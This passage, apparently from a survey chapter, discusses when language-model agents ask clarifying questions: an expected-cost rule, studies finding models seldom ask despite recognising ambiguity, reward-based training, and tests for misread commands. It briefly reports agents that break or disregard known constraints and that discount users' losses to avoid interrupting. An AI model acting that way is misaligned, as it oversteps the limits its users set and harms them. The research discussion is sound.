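It is hard to estimate p because a system that has misread a command usually has no sign that anything is wrong. If the true chance is 2 per cent but the system estimates 0.1 per cent, it calculates an expected loss of half a minute and doesn't ask. Shallow processing makes this worse, since such a system would be confident but mistaken when familiar wording has a new meaning. Developers can avoid relying on the estimate by requiring the system to ask before certain actions, however confident it is. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*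 (2026) points out that a premature action may be irreversible. For deletions, payments and public posts, L can be so large that almost any p justifies asking.

The rule also assumes that the system gives the user's losses their full weight. A system trained to finish tasks without interruption may in effect treat c as very high and give L little or no weight. *LHAW* (2026) tests part of this by removing details from long tasks, giving agents a tool for asking the user, and varying how much of a burden they believe a question to be. It also measures how much performance improves per question, which penalises an agent that asks about everything.

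### Do models ask when they should?

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models that can recognise an ambiguous question also ask for clarification. They used 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were first asked the questions in the ordinary way, and another model sorted their responses by whether they contained a direct answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. In a separate task, the ten models judged whether each question was ambiguous.

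Most models labelled ambiguous questions as ambiguous, often 60 to 80 per cent of the time. When simply given the question, they almost always answered it instead of asking for clarification. The Claude models asked most often, but in at most about 5 per cent of their responses to ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards answers that people rate as helpful, so models don't express their uncertainty.

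The gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it is probably smaller than it appears from these figures. Several models also called more than half of the unambiguous questions ambiguous, so they succeeded partly because they tended to call any question ambiguous. GPT-4, by contrast, tended to call questions unambiguous, recognising about 90 per cent of the unambiguous ones but only 15 to 27 per cent of the ambiguous ones.

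The test also gave the models little reason to ask. They had instructions to answer, and a wrong guess about a film wastes a few seconds of a user's time, so guessing may have been the right choice under the expected-cost rule. A model could also have given the actress for each of the three films, which would have been more useful than a question, but the sorting would have counted it as a direct answer. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI research assistants, uses better categories: responses that ask, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no awareness of the gap.

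People don't always ask either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared people and language models in conversations about placing blocks, and found that people seldom asked about ambiguous wording directly. Speakers often seemed to have left it vague for brevity, and spelling it out wouldn't have helped with the task. When the ambiguity did matter and nobody resolved it, it tended to make clarification necessary later. In one case a model asked what "the previous one" referred to and offered both possible interpretations. Failing to ask is therefore a fault only when the answer would change the action and a mistake would be serious.

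*AM-Bench* (2026) estimated how agents would perform on tasks with incomplete or ambiguous goals if they received the information they requested. The share of tasks they completed rose by 15.4 percentage points, and the share they did successfully rose by 15.3. The gain was much larger for incomplete goals than for ambiguous ones. Agents may notice missing information more readily than a second meaning, though the missing information may also just have been more useful. The estimates come from matched tasks with full instructions, so they don't account for users who answer badly or not at all.

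The same estimates showed little improvement in how often agents broke constraints. This is discouraging for safety, because the worst incidents in deployed systems involved constraints rather than goals. An agent needs to know the goal to make progress, so it will eventually notice if the goal is missing, but it can finish a task without noticing that a constraint was unclear. Asking for clarification also doesn't help when an agent knows the constraint and disregards it.

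Telling a model to ask when in doubt doesn't seem to be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models with such prompts either asked about every query or asked vague questions that didn't recover the missing information. They therefore trained models with two rewards. One depends on whether the query really was ambiguous, which teaches the model when to ask. The other measures how much the user's reply u helps a separate, unchanging model to find the correct answer a, given the conversation x:

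gain = log P(a | x, u) − log P(a | x)

If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.25 to 0.75, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. If the question was so vague that the reply leaves the probability at 0.25, the gain is zero. Developers can calculate the gain only when they know the correct answer, so it can serve as a training signal but not as a check during use.

Training can also reduce the number of questions. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), models asked a simulated user questions before starting on incomplete programming requests. A model trained to ask questions that matter to the task and that users can answer matched GPT-5's performance of 36.80 per cent, while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. *SpeakRL* (2025) also reports more successful tasks and shorter conversations after training. If each question takes a user two minutes, the smaller number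 saves about four minutes per request, which may determine whether people tolerate the questions.

### Testing before anything depends on it

Developers can estimate p before release by giving the system many wordings of the same command and counting the misreadings. To be 95 per cent confident that p is below 0.4 per cent, the break-even rate in the earlier example, a tester needs about 750 independent wordings without a misreading (0.996⁷⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). A developer who has tried 20 wordings without a misreading can rule out only rates above about 14 per cent (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). A system that misreads 5 per cent of wordings would pass a 20-wording test more than a third of the time.

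The wordings also have to resemble those of real users, including typos, half-finished sentences and changes of mind. The tester should pair each wording with a sensitivity test so that a system can't pass by ignoring the command.

Some tests should have no usable command. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaces the description of a task with "xxxx" partway through and lets the model either take an action or ask a question. It separates cases where the earlier steps suggest what to do next from those that leave a real choice open. An agent that has picked up a cup and is standing at the sink may reasonably wash it, but one that has just entered a kitchen with nothing to show what the user wants should ask.
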